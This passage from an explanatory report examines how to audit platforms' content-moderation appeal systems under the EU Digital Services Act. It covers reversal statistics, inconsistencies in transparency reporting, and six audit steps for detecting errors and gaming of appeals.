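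Users contested about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal systems in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission presents this as a success for users' rights. The reversal rate is good evidence that appeals helped many people, but it doesn't show how many of the decisions platforms didn't reverse were right.

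For July to December 2025, Maynard calculates that the largest platforms reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided.

| Service | Complaints | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15,411,338 | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7,012,932 | 9.6% |

The overall rate, including Google Search's 17.8 million complaints, would be 28% if Google reversed none of them and 56% if it reversed them all.

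Marketplaces have the highest rates, and the reason may be innocent. More than 90% of Google Shopping's moderation actions in the first half of 2025 were for what Google calls data defects. A merchant can often settle a dispute about product data by sending better information, which is harder to do in a dispute about hate speech. But a marketplace would also report a high rate if it accepted forged invoices.

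### How YouTube's rate fell from 56% to 9.6%

In its report for January to June 2025, Google listed 489,532 complaints about YouTube. It reversed 247,357 decisions and upheld 193,764, so it reversed 56% of those it ruled on. In the next half-year, it listed 14 times as many complaints, and the reversal rate fell to 9.6%.

These figures don't cover the same complaints. The later figure, from Maynard, combines ads with ordinary content, while the 489,532 excludes ads. An auditor who missed this difference might conclude that YouTube's first decisions had become far more accurate, that its reviewers had become much harsher, or that people had flooded the channel with junk.

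| YouTube complaints | Received | Reversed | Upheld | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content, January–June | 489,532 | 247,357 | 193,764 | 56.1% |
| Ads, January–June | 1,716,472 | 619,437 | 1,093,121 | 36.2% |
| Both, January–June | 2,206,004 | 866,794 | 1,286,885 | 40.2% |
| Both, July–December | 7,012,932 | About 673,000 | About 6.3 million | 9.6% |

Complaints therefore rose about threefold, not fourteenfold, and the rate fell from 40% to 9.6%. Including ads explains about a third of the apparent fall.

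The rest could come from junk appeals or a change in counting, the same causes already suggested for the jump in suspensions. But even if all 1.5 million suspensions that YouTube reported were complaints Google closed without assessing, leaving them out would raise the rate to only about 12%.

The later figures could occur even if nothing changed for people who post videos. If YouTube again reversed 247,357 decisions about ordinary content and upheld 193,764, it must have reversed about 6.5% of the contested decisions about ads. An auditor can test this by comparing each category with the same category in the earlier report.

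The 56% is also a poor measure of how well YouTube removes videos, because Google explains that most of the reversals concerned limits on earning money from a video. YouTube reversed at least 123,679 of these limits in a period when it imposed about 265,000 on its own initiative. It also restricted the visibility of about 52 million items, and all other reversals equal at most 0.24% of that number. These comparisons are rough because some reversals concern decisions from earlier months, but they suggest that YouTube often withdrew limits on earnings and seldom restored removed material.

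*Building a Cross-Platform DSA View*, a blog post about the same EU data, recommends following one platform over time because a platform's methods stay consistent. The YouTube figures show that such comparisons can still mislead, and Google warns that differences between its reports may not reflect real improvements.

Other platforms have changed their figures too. TikTok first included comments in its count of removed content in the second half of 2025, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*. Snap, which owns Snapchat, replaced its report for the same period about a month after publishing it (*European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)*, 2026). Before comparing two periods, an auditor should check which services and kinds of content each figure covers, whether it counts people or complaints, and whether the platform has corrected it. The largest platforms published another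 round of reports in August 2026, which gives auditors a second period under the new template.

### How reliable the reports are

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) says the new common template would let people check the reports against the Transparency Database, where platforms file a statement of reasons for each moderation decision.

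Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) made that check for eight large social media platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, using 630 million statements. They compared two sources' counts of the actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its terms. The two counts should agree.

| Service | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
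|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 million | 48.25 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

For user content on YouTube, the report lists about 176 times as many actions as the database. Snapchat had the opposite mismatch. It reported 2,961 actions in response to ordinary users' notices of illegal content, while the database had more than 1.7 million.

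Trujillo and colleagues also scored each platform from 1 to 5. X got 4.67 for its report but only 1 for its database entries, which suggests that separate teams prepare the two. YouTube's report scored lowest, at 3.5, partly because of its formatting. The scores involve some judgment, unlike the mismatched counts. Trujillo and colleagues recommend checking every report with software before publication.

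This study shows that, for some platforms, the total number of decisions depends so much on the source that dividing reversals by it is not a safe way to estimate errors. The study concentrates on moderation actions and notices, so it doesn't show that the reversal rates are wrong.

The Digital Services Act also requires yearly independent audits of the largest platforms. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but must give it access to data and premises. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines and found significant discrepancies in how they carried out their transparency duties. It compares platform auditors to bank auditors, who examine procedures instead of every transaction. An auditor of appeals has to examine individual cases as well as procedures, because a forged invoice can pass through a procedure that staff followed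 perfectly. The six steps below therefore begin with individual cases.

### Step 1: recheck a random sample of decisions

The auditor should take separate random samples of decisions that nobody appealed, appeals that failed and appeals that succeeded. In the earlier example of a service that removes a million posts, 970,400 removals drew no appeal, and about 1% of those were wrong. Of the 10,960 posts that reviewers restored, 1,960, or 18%, should have stayed down. The auditor couldn't work out either error rate from the 37% overturn rate. With a sample of 1,000 from each group, the auditor could estimate the first error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points and the second to within about 2.4.

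The people rechecking shouldn't know the original outcome, and they should verify documents at the source.

If people are gaming the channel, the mistakes will tend to share a feature, such as the same invoice template among wrongful restorations, or notices protecting the same businessman among wrongful removals. Mistakes can also happen because the rule is hard to apply. Having two people judge each case separately helps to distinguish the two causes. If they often disagree, the rule is probably unclear. If they agree that the restorations were wrong, and the files share a supplier who doesn't exist, someone is probably gaming the channel.

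### Step 2: recheck abandoned appeals

A service that counts only completed appeals can't tell who gave up because of its form. The auditor should sample people who started an appeal but didn't finish, and review their cases as if they had. If 10% of them would have won, compared with 11% of people who finish, the form is discouraging good and bad appeals at almost the same rate.

Abandoned appeals can also be a sign of gaming. Someone may open hundreds of appeals to learn what triggers the filter, then abandon each one after reading the reason for the decision. In copyright disputes, many uploaders may abandon appeals against the same claimant because it is demanding money to withdraw its strikes.

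But people also leave because the form is confusing, they run out of time, or the claimant has shown them a valid contract. A short, optional question about why they stopped would help, as would checking what they did next. Someone who opens one appeal and never returns was probably discouraged. If an account uploads a slightly altered copy after each abandoned appeal, its owner is probably testing the filter.

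### Step 3: measure how concentrated filings are

The auditor should count how many filings come from the most active 1% of filers, and calculate results per filer as well as per filing. Suppose 10,000 people each file one appeal and 60% win. Then one advertiser's software files 40,000 appeals that all fail. The overturn rate per filing drops from 60% to 12%, although nothing has changed for the original 10,000 people. The average overturn rate per filer is still about 60%.

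Signs of gaming include one filer sending thousands of baseless claims, or hundreds of supposedly separate accounts sharing a payment card, a device or a forged document. Heavy filing can also be innocent, since a charity or a newspaper may have many valid cases. Similar wording is weak evidence of gaming, and credit bureaus have wrongly discarded disputes because of it. The auditor should recheck a random sample of each heavy filer's cases and measure the share that had no basis.

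### Step 4: follow restored accounts

For the next 90 days or so, the auditor should compare restored accounts with similar accounts that the service never banned. If gaming is common, many restored accounts will quickly return to the conduct that got them banned, or change hands and start selling something new. If one reviewer restored many of these accounts, that may point to bribery, though that reviewer may handle the riskiest cases.

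A second ban doesn't prove that the restoration was a mistake. A faulty classifier may flag the same harmless work again, such as a recruiter's handling of security specialists' résumés. Services may also watch restored accounts more closely and so find more violations.

Suppose a service again bans 100 of 1,000 restored accounts, but only 20 of 1,000 similar accounts. Staff who don't know the accounts' history then review these bans and find that 60 of the 100 were wrong and all 20 were right. That leaves 40 correct bans among the restored accounts and 20 among the similar ones, so the real difference is 20 accounts, not 80. AI companies should publish this comparison alongside their overturn rates because it would help explain jumps like Anthropic's.

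### Step 5: submit test appeals

An auditor can test how easily reviewers are fooled by mixing test appeals into the ordinary queue. Some of these appeals should be valid and others invalid, including a few with forged documents. The service should agree to the test in advance, and the auditor should use only accounts and material created for it, because a false copyright notice against a real person's work, for example, would harm that person and could break the law.

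The results also make the overturn rate more useful. Let *a* be the share of valid test appeals that reviewers grant, *b* the share of false ones they grant, and *r* the overturn rate for real appeals. If *m* is the share of real appeals that have merit, then

*r* = *ma* + (1 − *m*)*b*, so *m* = (*r* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

In the example of a million removals, reviewers grant 90% of valid appeals and 10% of the others, and the overturn rate is 37%. The formula gives (0.37 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or about 34%, which matches the 10,000 valid appeals out of 29,600. The other 66% include sincere appeals as well as attempts at gaming.

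The estimate is reliable only if the auditor's test appeals are about as persuasive as real appeals without merit. If the real ones are more persuasive and win 20% of the time, the share with merit falls to about 24%. The auditor should therefore copy tactics from confirmed frauds and repeat the test as those tactics change.

If false test appeals succeed, people could game the channel, but this doesn't prove that anyone does. The evidence of actual gaming is stronger if real cases contain the same kind of forgery, or if false appeals succeed only when a paid consultant submits them. If reviewers accept a single false appeal, the forgery may simply have been too good for any reasonable reviewer to catch. If reviewers also reject many valid test appeals, they may be overworked or poorly trained.

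### Step 6: compare languages and incomes

A channel can fail one group even when its average results look good. The auditor should compare how often people appeal, how many finish and how many win across languages, alongside the error rates from the first step.

Google publishes part of this for Maps. Its automated decisions were right 93% of the time in English but only 72% in Maltese. The 95% confidence intervals, 87–96% and 64–79%, don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Google lists no Maltese-language moderators for Maps, Play, Shopping or YouTube, although it sometimes uses translation tools.

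A fraudster could file appeals in the language that reviewers understand least. The auditor might then see a surge of successful appeals in Maltese from accounts that normally post in another language. But honest Maltese speakers should also win more often, because the software makes more mistakes about their posts. The auditor can tell fraudulent appeals from honest ones by having Maltese speakers recheck the restored posts.

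Outsiders can't make this comparison for most social media platforms. According to Trujillo and colleagues, only Facebook and Instagram reported the accuracy of their automated systems for all 24 official EU languages. YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat reported it by country, which hides how accurate the systems are in minority languages.

Income is harder to study because services rarely know it, and they shouldn't ask every appellant. An auditor could use the average income of the appellant's area, or survey volunteers. If people in richer areas win more often, some may be paying consultants who forge documents or bribe staff, or people there may just have more time, better records and more practice writing formal letters. The auditor can test the effect of writing by submitting the same facts and evidence in polished and in plain language. If the polished version wins more often, the service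 should replace open-ended statements with short questions about the facts.
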